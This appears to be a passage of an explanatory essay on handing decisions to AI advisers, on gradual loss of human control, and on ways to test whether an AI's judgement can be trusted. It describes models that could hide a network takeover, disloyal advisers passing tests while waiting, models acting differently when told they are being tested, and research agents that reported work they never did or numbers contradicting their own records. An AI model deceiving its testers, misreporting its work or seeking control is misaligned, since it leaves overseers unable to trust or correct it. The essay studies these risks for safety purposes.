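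Kokotajlo replied that the analogy left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms and asked for better ones. He thought the concepts could be tested but agreed that they should be easier to measure. His reply does not answer whether anyone would recognise the moment.

The commenter is probably right, and Kokotajlo's definition suggests why. Whether a company has handed over trust depends on what its AI systems can do, so it can happen without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose a company lets a model maintain its network security. In March the model could not hide an attempt to take over the network, but in June the company installs an upgrade that could. The model's access and task stay the same, and the board is unlikely to have discussed a routine upgrade with its adviser.

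Tests of what a model can do could help show when the change happens. Another commenter cites Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which found that the model probably could not carry out significant, subtle sabotage without often making it obvious. If a later model fails such an assessment, the company at least knows that it is now relying on the model's intentions. But someone has to respond to that result by deciding whether to continue, and other incentives discourage this. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deference, worries that companies will keep training stronger models while putting off any deliberate handover, because a handover sounds more frightening than a better model.

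Decision handoffs can be just as hard to see when the AI system is officially only an adviser. One reader of Kokotajlo's draft describes a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings that an AI system wrote. Even when he rejects its recommendation, he may still be choosing among options it selected, using facts it supplied. Counting only how often he followed its advice would understate its influence.

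### Deferring on some tasks first

Greenblatt describes how a gradual handover might work. In his account, people's ability to protect themselves if an AI system turned out to be hostile can vary continuously, and so can the range of work they trust it to do unchecked. A company could therefore hand over hard-to-check safety research early and strategy last.

His plan does not require the first systems to be perfect, because he hopes they will improve their successors. Systems in what he calls the "Basin of Good Deference" are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, and those successors do the same for theirs. Systems outside it may pass on their faults or make them worse.

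Suppose people could score a system's fitness for this work from 0 to 100, and the basin starts at 70. Each new generation scores 1.5 times as far from 70 as the one before, on the same side. The table shows two companies whose first systems are almost equally good.

| Generation | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 68 |
| Second | 73 | 67 |
| Third | 74.5 | 65.5 |
| Fourth | 76.8 | 63.3 |
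| Seventh | 92.8 | 47.2 |

If the companies' tests are accurate to within five points, neither company can be sure which side of 70 it is on until the fourth generation. By then, AI systems have built three generations of successors. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a gradual handover is hard to judge by its early results. The critical choice was to let the first system build the second, when success and failure looked much the same.

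Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how it works or how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, people could still defer to AI systems on other tasks, but not on how to make further deference go well. If it exists and the first systems are good enough, he gives them a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even if they start only about a month ahead of outside dangers such as a rival's AI. The systems could use that month to gain more time, for example by negotiating with rivals.

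Kokotajlo expects alignment to take longer. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he says that it will probably take more than a year and that developers may have to stop and start again several times. He says that even a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might need a few years. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Greenblatt's month is only the initial lead. But both depend on people first producing aligned AI researchers, and no later step can make up for a failure to do so.

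Greenblatt's gradual plan also has uneven steps. He guesses that most of the difficulty is in building systems that can safely match top human experts on about a month of work, and that extending this to a decade of work is easier. He also thinks that once systems are well inside the basin, a company should move to full deference, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete. In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, he equates full deference with an almost complete decision handoff on safety at an AI company. Staff might therefore give up smaller decisions over a long period, then the last strategic ones quite quickly.

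The right moment for that move also depends on outside events. Greenblatt would defer once his best guess is that deferring is better than the alternatives, and he warns that deferring at that point could be extremely risky if time is running out. Suppose an adviser recommends waiting every month from January to May and is right each time. In June a rival gets close to building a dangerous system, and deferring becomes the lesser risk, although the company's own systems have not improved. The adviser's five correct answers show that it can recognise an unfit system, but not that it can tell when such a system has become the best choice available.

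### Taking control back

A gradual handover would be much safer if people could reverse it. The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might return decisions to humans. They might do this because they concluded that the handover had been a mistake, because they had finished a limited task such as dealing with a rogue AI, or because they found that they could not remain trustworthy if they became more capable. According to the post, this is likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions during the handover.

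A reader of the post replies that keeping the institutions is not enough, because the people in them may lose the ability to do the work. Someone who only reviews an AI system's proposals gets no practice in thinking of options, choosing under pressure and carrying the choice through. AI systems also tend to take over the most demanding decisions first, and those are the ones that taught people judgement. Reviewers could still sound competent long after losing the ability to do the work themselves, and the loss would go unnoticed as long as the AI systems performed well.

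The adviser's success can therefore make its mistakes harder to correct. A ministry that has followed good advice for ten years has a strong record but may have no officials left who could manage without the adviser. To prevent this, officials would have to keep doing some difficult work from start to finish, even when the AI system did it better.

Governments could also make the handover reversible. Kokotajlo's group has proposed an agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would ban rapid intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence until about 2040. AI would pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts until alignment was solved. But computing power would keep growing meanwhile. If the agreement collapsed, the countries could resume their race with ten or a hundred times as much, and go faster than if they had never slowed down.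 The plan would therefore let each side disable the other's new data centres, or would put the centres in third countries where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

Plan A shows that when progress is slow, a decision stays reversible only if someone arranges for it to. The plan also ends in a handover. In the online discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, one author says that by the last stage people should in practice mostly be handing over to AI systems, though making the systems philosophically competent enough may be very difficult. Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5–20%.

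### When every step is reasonable

Control can also pass to AI systems without anyone planning a handover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do the work, fund the state through taxes on their profits and staff its security forces, governments lose much of their reason to care what people want. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

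People can hand over control step by step without any AI system plotting against them. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have, and a government automates its army because its rivals are doing so. Those that refuse fall behind. Politicians may still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Protecting people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the state for money and have less leverage over it because it no longer depends on them.

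The results of handing over control would look good for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer and public services improve while human influence shrinks. In the worse stage, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. An examiner who scored an adviser during the first stage would find that nearly all its recommendations to automate had worked. Evidence was missing or slow in the restricted-access and pause decisions on the earlier ladder, but here it arrives quickly and misleadingly favors more automation.

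A simplified example shows how steps that each look reversible can add up to something irreversible. Suppose a government has 20 departments and hands them to AI systems one at a time, and each department's staff then leave for other work. Restarting a department with human staff takes 40 experienced officials, and each department that people still run can lend five. After twelve handovers, the remaining eight departments can lend exactly 40, so the government can still restart any one of the twelve. After the thirteenth, it can find only 35 and can no longer restart any of the thirteen, including those it handed over years earlier.

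The thirteenth department to be handed over might be the parks department. Its handover is no larger than the twelfth and may save as much money. The government would learn that it had passed a threshold only by trying to restart a department, and it has no reason to try while the departments are running well. An examiner who scores the adviser on cost and quality of service could find it right 20 times out of 20.

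It would also be odd to blame the adviser for the thirteenth recommendation. If it had advised against that handover and for the next one, the next one would have crossed the threshold instead. The adviser erred by answering twenty questions about single departments without raising the question of how many the government should keep control of. Nobody had asked it that question, so its record contains no answer to score.

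*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or defining event causes. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come later, as AI spreads through society. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of new laws, but they list where the critical thresholds lie as an open research question. Until someone answers it, a government could watch all these measures rise without knowing when to stop handing over control.

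### Would people really go along with it?

The department example assumes that nobody objects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for much the same assumption. These accounts include many feedback loops that make things worse, but hardly any in which people see what is happening and resist. People have often shaped or opposed new technologies. Workers, voters or officials might do the same with AI, so the path could branch, reverse or jump.

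This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder. They also believe people can still intervene. Jedlička offers historical comparisons as illustrations, not as proof that resistance to AI would succeed. In the department example, a protest after the thirteenth handover would come too late.

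Resistance could also force abrupt decisions even when control is handed over gradually. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people expecting a technological threshold, whether or not the technology has reached it. He compares the effect of these expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If millions of people suddenly concluded that they were about to lose control to AI, a government might have to decide within days whether to shut down systems that ran its hospitals and tax office. An adviser that had helped introduce those systems over ten years would have no track record of removing them all at once.

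### The choice to let AI build its successors

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, expects people to face a recognisable choice. In a Guardian interview published on December 2, 2025, under the headline *Ultimate Risk AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, he said that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Doing so could start a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control. He urged governments and society to engage with what he called "the biggest decision".

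If Kaplan is right, people will at least know when to ask whether their adviser is fit for the question. But a company can also make this choice in steps. It can let AI systems write the code for a training run, then run the experiments, then decide which experiments to run, and finally judge whether the next model is safe to build. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so some of these steps are already under way. A company could reach the last step without anyone deciding to let AI build its successors.

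The earlier parts of a handover provide practice. A company can let a model choose the experiments for a small training run, compare its choices with those of its own researchers, and then let it choose for a larger run. This comparison stops working when the researchers can no longer tell which choice was better. The critical choice is whether to continue past that point, because from then on they have to rely on the model's judgement of a successor that neither they nor the model has seen. A law or company policy could require a separate decision there, as Plan A's pause would. Without that requirement, Kaplan's biggest decision might be treated as only a change in who reviews the experiments.

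*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues the opposite, that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger thinks this could happen as gradually as one generation succeeds another, but still expects it to involve some separate decisions. For example, AI systems could do much of the economy's work without having control, but a full handover would require giving them control of the legal system. The post proposes first testing them on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then having a period in which people make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. It also calls for a legal process for taking control back, similar to a constitutional convention.

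A decision that people can identify may still look much smaller than it is. One of the blogger's proposals is to give AI systems political rights. Suppose a country's parliament gives AI systems the vote when they would make up 1% of the electorate, and their number then doubles every year while the number of human voters stays the same. After seven years, they would outnumber human voters by 128 to 99. Parliament would have made one clear decision on a known date, but it would hardly affect the first few elections. By the time an examiner could see what the decision had done, repealing it would require the consent of the new majority.

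### Which parts people can practise

Some parts of a handover have good predecessors and others have none. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Part of the handover | A smaller version | What the smaller version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that people can check | Earlier work of the same kind | Little |
| Decisions that people can still overrule | Similar decisions with less at stake | Little, while people can still form their own view |
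| Research on the next model | Smaller training runs | A successor that people can't evaluate |
| Taking control back | Restarting one department by hand | The loss of skills everywhere at once |
| Giving AI systems the power to take over | Trusting a model with a codebase or a hospital | A prize worth a disloyal system's wait, and no way to recover |
| The combined effect of many handovers | A town that hands over nearly all its offices | A world with nobody left to help |

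The upper rows support the gradual view. A company that defers to an adviser on work it can check and decisions it can overrule will learn a good deal about the adviser's competence, and can stop if the results are bad. Greenblatt's plan is strongest in these cases, because it keeps people in charge of strategy while that evidence builds up.

Doctors, police and other hospitals can intervene if a hospital's AI system starts to harm patients. A system that could defeat all of them would not face that check, and its good conduct in the hospital is weak evidence of what it would do with that power if it were disloyal. People who rank handovers of control only by possible loss can miss this difference, because a hospital then falls somewhere between a codebase and the world, and the increase in stakes looks gradual.

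Studying a town can give some warning about the combined effect. If the town automates nearly everything and its officials forget how to do their jobs, researchers can see how this dependence develops, including how long it took and which skills disappeared first. But the town can still reverse its handover by hiring officials from elsewhere. That would not be possible if every town and country had done the same, so the town's experience would not show whether a whole society could recover.

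## Making test decisions where real ones are missing

A company that has never made a decision comparable to a critical one can try to create a test decision. Ryan Greenblatt explained why this is hard in a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research. The tests must cover work that nobody could have checked, in conditions too dangerous to try even once. Thousands or hundreds of thousands of AI copies may also do this work at once, for months. Testers therefore have to use different work on a smaller scale, and they need some reason to believe the results will carry over. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls a closely related problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

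Greenblatt suggests several tests to substitute for the missing decisions. Failing one of these tests does little harm, so none reproduces the possible loss or the irreversibility of a critical decision. The tests differ in how well they match the kind of problem and how clearly people can see the result. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Substitute | Is the kind of problem the same? | How clearly does the result show? |
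|---|---|---|
| Another field that people can judge | Partly: the work is open-ended, but the subject differs | Quite clearly, if experts review it |
| Past problems withheld from training | Partly | Clearly for discoveries, poorly for decisions |
| Unpublished research | Yes for research, much less for strategy | Fairly clearly, against the researchers' own work |
| Interviews and narrow exams | Only a small part of it | Quickly, where experts agree on the answer |
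| Forecasting | One part of strategy | Very clearly, once the event has happened |
| Trial projects in the real field | Yes | Only as far as people can check the work |

### Advisers that can tell they are being tested

Greenblatt assumes that the AI is not trying to deceive its testers, that nobody has tampered with the training data, and that the AI does not behave differently just because it is obviously in a test. Without these assumptions, a disloyal adviser waiting for a larger decision could pass every test in the table. He treats deception as a separate problem, though he thinks it accounts for much of the difficulty of deferring safely. He would still start testing before anyone is sure the AI is honest, because some lessons about getting good work out of it would probably still apply. If it were clearly deceiving people, he would put more of the effort into stopping the deception.

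The assumption about tests can fail even without any sign of a hidden plan. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either high or low, which gave 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to attack from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. Chupilkin then repeated everything with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

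The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Without the added sentence, the chance of success influenced the ratings most for 17 models, and civilian victims did for three. With it, civilian victims had the most influence for 12 models, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. There was no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

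A tester who bluntly announced their purpose would have overestimated how cautious these models are and been wrong about what drives their advice. Few careful testers would be that blunt, and Chupilkin does not conclude that any model was deceiving anyone. The experiment only loosely resembles a real decision about war, and no later event can show which rating was right. It does suggest an easy precaution of running every test with and without signs that it is a test, and comparing the answers.

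### Borrowing a field that people can judge

Greenblatt expects the most thorough tests to come from analogies with other fields. His example is string theory, a heavily researched branch of physics. Testers could give the AI an early, confused state of such a field, withhold the later discoveries, and measure how much sensible progress it makes on its own. They could also place arbitrary restrictions on an easier task until it resembles a harder one.

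Setting up such a test would take a lot of work, and a good result might not carry over to strategy. Advice on whether to halt a training run depends partly on whose losses the adviser counts and how it weighs them, whereas the correctness of a physics derivation doesn't depend on what its author wants. An AI could therefore be an excellent physicist and still give advice that serves the wrong aims.

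An AI may also fail to apply a skill when the problem looks different. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports on models that learned from simpler versions of a task and then faced harder ones, as when someone who has practised three-step plans has to make a five-step one. All but one of the training methods improved results on the harder versions, but when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the improvement was almost zero and results sometimes got worse. Moving from physics to bargaining with a rival changes far more than the form of the problem.

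### Keeping the past out of training

Testers can use historical events as the answers to a test if the AI has not already read about them. They can filter later events out of its training data or train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. Several groups have taken the second approach. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and a set of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 for checking that its knowledge stops in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B, whose versions stop at dates between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

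A tester could give the 1913 model the diplomatic messages of July 1914 and ask it what Austria-Hungary should do. Nobody appears to have published a test of policy advice like this, and the models are still too weak to be serious advisers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe a 2026 of steamships and railways. Even if such a model gave excellent advice about 1914, the company would have a track record for that model and not for its own adviser, which was trained on far more text, including accounts of how the First World War began.

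Testers could instead ask a current model about events since its training ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the cutoff dates developers announce are unreliable. A date may cover only the main stage of training, and the model may learn a little about later events from user feedback collected afterward. A model's release date is a safer cutoff, provided nobody adds newer information to its instructions. But this approach leaves only recent decisions, whose results are the least settled.

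Greenblatt thinks strategic judgement is harder to test on historical cases than research is. One reason is that we can't rerun a decision the way we can recheck a discovery. In October 1962 President Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba instead of bombing the Soviet missiles there. The crisis ended without a war, but that isn't enough reason to give full marks to an adviser that recommends a blockade. Nobody knows what would have followed an air strike, and a blockade with a one-in-three chance of causing a nuclear war would still have avoided one two times out of three.

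Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, add that governments hide what they want and deliberately mislead one another, so even the facts a grader needs may be disputed. Governments also pursue security, wealth and political survival at the same time, so deciding what counts as success is partly a political choice. Two graders with the same facts could reasonably give the same advice different marks.

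### Unpublished research as an answer key

Testing an AI on unpublished research avoids the problem of it having already seen the answers. Greenblatt suggests using unpublished work from MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. Some of this work is probably close to the hardest research people would want AI to do. Testers could give the AI the original question and see whether its findings match or improve on the researchers' own.

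Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test of this kind. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model is working with data unlike the data it learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

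The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas stopped working. On the first question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the second, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

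An adviser that settles too early and defends its choice against criticism would be dangerous to a board, and a test of engineering skill would not have revealed the problem. The gap was also hard to predict. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a series of errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. The transfer formula requires someone to estimate the chance that competence carries over, and these specialists misjudged where the agents' competence would end.

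The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report finding nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which could have affected the design and how they interpreted the results.

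A larger test has since produced a similar result with newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and to write down the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 and could read the conditions beforehand, but none of the 135 resulting papers met them all.

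Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. The check was strict, since failing one item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead needs checking by a different grader. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in their agents' final papers, so the rate of misrepresentation may depend a good deal on the model, the instructions and the strictness of the check.

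Both tests used problems similar to those in real research and gave results within weeks or months. They are less similar to a governance adviser's work, because their questions could be settled by computer experiments, and experts had already worked on them or said what a good answer would need. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that conceptual work is harder to evaluate, because often the best check people have is to think about it. That check is unreliable even for ordinary papers. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same set of papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

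An unpublished answer is also useful as a test only until someone publishes it. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is already public, so a future model may have read it. A company that wants to retest its adviser after every update needs a steady supply of good research whose authors are willing to keep it secret.

### Exams and simulated crises

An interview or exam tests one narrow skill. Testers might check whether an AI can reproduce experts' judgement on a difficult conceptual question, or whether it follows its rules in a very unusual case. Greenblatt thinks such tests are most useful for telling quickly whether a change has made the AI better or worse. They are much less useful for deciding whether it is good enough. Marking an answer by how closely it resembles an expert's is also risky, because an AI that finds a better answer will lose marks.

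*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exam that covered seven models, 400 geopolitical scenarios and 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. The answers varied substantially between models and with the country a model was told to represent. A foreign ministry can therefore learn from the exam that its choice of model matters, but not which model gives the best advice.

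Pozniak and Sania propose splitting foreign-policy work into smaller tasks that people can evaluate, checking the steps of the reasoning, and leaving people to combine the results. They screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects and found only 12 papers that tested AI on foreign policy or something close to it. Their method would test many of the separate judgements behind a halt, but not whether the adviser can combine them.

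Simulated crises, such as Payne's nuclear games, test the judgements together. But each of his games took its own course, which makes it hard to tell what caused a particular decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) avoids this by fixing the first nine rounds of a fictional crisis over a resource called "oranium". Nine models play the strategic adviser to the only country with nuclear weapons, and each chooses only the tenth and last move. Only the language of the prompt changes, so a consistent difference in the advice must come from the language.

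With the same design, testers could keep the crisis fixed and raise the number of lives at risk tenfold at a time, from ten to a billion, asking for advice hundreds of times at each level. An abrupt change in the advice at, say, a million lives would reveal a break that no collection of real decisions could show. Finding no abrupt change would be weaker evidence, because the losses exist only in the prompt and the adviser may respond to a billion fictional deaths much as it would to a thousand.

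*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a bargaining game about Greenland's sovereignty. Like Payne's games, it has no human players for comparison, and the paper recommends recruiting policy students or experts for the next version.

### Forecasts and the choice not taken

Forecasting gives the clearest scores of any of these tests, because anyone can check the forecasts once the answers are known. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt imagines an AI that nobody has trained to make forecasts. Testers give it a very large budget and ask for the most accurate forecasts possible. To do well, it has to work out how to train a copy of itself for the task, decide which evidence to trust, and combine several methods that may disagree. These are some of the abilities a strategist needs. The test is much less useful if developers have already trained the AI on forecasting, because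 the AI may have learned a routine that works only for forecasting.

A board also needs forecasts for options it may not choose. Suppose the adviser predicts that a rival will overtake the company within six months if the company pauses, but not if it continues. Once the board chooses, it can score only one of these forecasts. For small decisions, the company can get round this by choosing at random. If it has a hundred releases where a week's delay would make little difference, it can toss a coin to decide whether to delay each one, then score the forecast for whichever option comes up. Over the series, it learns how well the adviser predicts the effects of both options. No sensible board would toss a coin over whether to halt AI development, so this method isn't available for the decisions where the advice matters most.

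### Extrapolating from work that people can check

All of these tests leave a gap between the work people can grade and the work they will eventually hand over to AI. Ideally, Greenblatt would plot how well an AI does hard-to-check tasks against how carefully people oversaw its training and how long its training tasks were. Nobody can plot performance on work that no one can judge, but a company can create a similar gap with easier work. It can deliberately train copies of a model on short tasks with limited oversight, then test them on longer tasks that experts can still grade if they spend enough time.

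Suppose a company is comparing two training methods. With each method, it trains one copy of the model on tasks of up to a day, another on tasks of up to a week, and a third on tasks of up to a month. Experts then grade all the copies on projects that would take a person three months. The percentages are invented.

| Longest task in training | How many times longer the test project is | Acceptable projects, method A | Acceptable projects, method B |
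|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 | 90% | 90% |
| One week | 13 | 89% | 75% |
| One working day | 65 | 88% | 60% |

The company plans to train its final model on one-month tasks and rely on it for three-year projects, which are 36 times longer. If only that ratio matters, the result should lie between the last two rows. Method A would produce acceptable work 88% or 89% of the time, and method B between 60% and 75%. A company that had tested only the copies trained on one-month tasks would have thought the two methods equally good. The company could also repeat the exercise with hasty and careful reviewers to see how much the quality of oversight matters. Greenblatt hopes to find a method like A, whose results barely depend on the limits of training, but he does not expect the measurements to be this tidy.

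Factors other than the ratio may also matter. A three-year project could require the AI to change its whole approach halfway through, which no three-month project required. Experts may also overlook the same kind of mistake in every test, in which case method A's steady scores would only show that it produces work experts like. To check for this, Greenblatt would use weaker graders to choose a method, then have better graders mark the same work and see how far the score falls. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* also warns that on tasks that are hard to verify, ability can improve smoothly while the measured score stays flat and then jumps, so extrapolating from the flat part would miss the jump.

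Early experiments on how far training carries over were encouraging. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one and found that it often did better than the weaker model. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions helped with hard ones almost as much as training on hard questions did. Sun and colleagues reported the same year that training carried over to harder problems more reliably for models that grade answers than for models that write them.

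Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less carry-over between difficulty levels. They ranked the questions in six well-known test sets by how thousands of models had done on them and divided each set into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew. With a large enough gap, some models did worse than they had before the extra training. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest tenth helped with the next few levels but stopped helping from about the middle upwards.

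The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that every method except basic training of this sort helped with harder versions. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) also reports success with a method that includes learning from rewards. A small model that had practised only on Rubik's cubes scrambled by three turns could also solve some scrambled by four or five.

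All these experiments use problems of the same kind with clear answers, so they fairly test whether competence holds up as problems get harder. They don't test whether it holds up as the stakes rise, and most measure how much training improves performance, whereas a board wants to know what an adviser's past results predict. Still, the finding that ability carries over best between neighbouring levels of difficulty supports the earlier advice to test just below the decision that matters.

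People may also put the levels in the wrong order. Kordi and colleagues found that the usual human measures of difficulty, such as the school grade a question is meant for, mostly had little to do with how hard the question was for models. The number of steps in the solution predicted difficulty fairly well in one set of mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.49) but not in another (−0.08). A board that starts by testing its adviser on decisions that seem easy to the board's members may be choosing some of the hardest decisions for the adviser.

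### A trial one-fifth as long

Trial projects in the real field test the most relevant kind of problem, because the AI does the work that people want to hand over. But the results are hard to judge. An employer can learn a lot from a new employee's first few weeks because people vary in familiar ways, but AI systems vary in less familiar ways. Developers may also change a system so much between trials that the two versions differ more than any two employees would.

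Greenblatt argues that at least the length of the work need not be a serious obstacle. Suppose a company expects to defer for five months to AI systems that work 50 times as fast as people. In that time, the systems would do as much as a person does in nearly 21 years. The company could first run a one-month trial, in which the systems would do just over four years' worth of work. It would then have to extrapolate only fivefold in duration, compared with 36-fold in the previous example. The trial would add less than a fifth to the schedule, because the AI systems' own work takes up only part of it.

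The gap in danger does not shrink as much, because the trial may have to leave out the most dangerous steps, such as training a more powerful successor. Greenblatt would include those steps only if earlier tests had shown that including them was reasonably safe.

One trial also provides very little evidence about how often such projects fail. By the standard used earlier for clean records, one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and ten successes with a rate as high as 26%. The company could run ten trials at once, but each would take computing power from other work, and all ten could share a fault that appears only in the second month.

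The hardest part is checking what the AI systems have done. Greenblatt points out that in some fields, reviewing a project that would take people years could take them many months or years, because they have to absorb so much context. Suppose reviewing takes a fifth of the time a person would have needed to do the work. Four years' worth of conceptual research from a one-month trial would then take about ten months to review. Extra reviewers would help only if they could divide the work, which is hard when an argument runs through the whole project.

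The company would probably have replaced the model by the time the test results came in. Greenblatt expects testing to be a mess if a company has only a few months for it, and much easier if slower progress or a coordinated pause allows a few years. So a company may need a pause before it can tell whether to trust a model's advice about pausing.
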